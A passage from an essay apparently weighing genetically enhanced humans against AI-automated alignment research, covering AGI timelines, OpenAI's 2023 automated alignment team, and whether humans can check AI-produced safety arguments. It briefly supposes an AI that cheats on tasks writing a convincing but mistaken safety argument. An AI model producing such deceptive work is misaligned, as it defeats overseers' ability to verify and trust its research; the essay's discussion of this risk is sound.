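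Timing weakens this objection somewhat, though. If AGI comes in the next fifteen years, children selected now will neither hasten nor prevent it. They could affect the outcome only if AI is much harder to build than it looks or if governments hold it back, and an effective ban would limit the harm they could do. They would still make the ban harder to enforce, because a brilliant programmer might find a way to build AGI on hardware too modest for inspectors to notice.

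Benson-Tilsen also suggests that a credible plan for more capable humans would weaken the main public argument for AGI, that it will bring abundance. He doesn't expect a large effect, since many developers want money or status and would find another argument.

### Using AI to do the research

The main alternative is to let AI do the safety research. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, but the idea has persisted. AI is available now, and developers can make as many copies of a good AI researcher as they can afford, whereas children enhanced before birth would have to grow up before they could help.

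The plan relies on safety methods being easier to check than to invent. People who couldn't have come up with a method might still recognise a good one, just as a reader can follow a proof they couldn't have found. This is clearly true for some safety work. For example, if an AI proposes a better way to detect lies in other models, researchers can plant lies and count how many the method catches. It is much less clear how they would check an argument that a design will stay safe once it is far more capable than any existing system. A mistaken argument could look convincing, and the AI that wrote it might be one of those that cheat on ordinary tasks.

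McAleese recommends steps people can take today to get some of the benefits of enhancement, such as turning vague safety problems into concrete tests and breaking large problems into parts that moderately talented researchers can handle. Both would also help AIs do safety research, since AI improves fastest where it can measure success. The more of the safety problem that can be handled this way, the less need there is for people with an IQ of 205. Judging the rest would still take human insight, which for at least the next twenty years will have to come almost entirely from people who have already been born.
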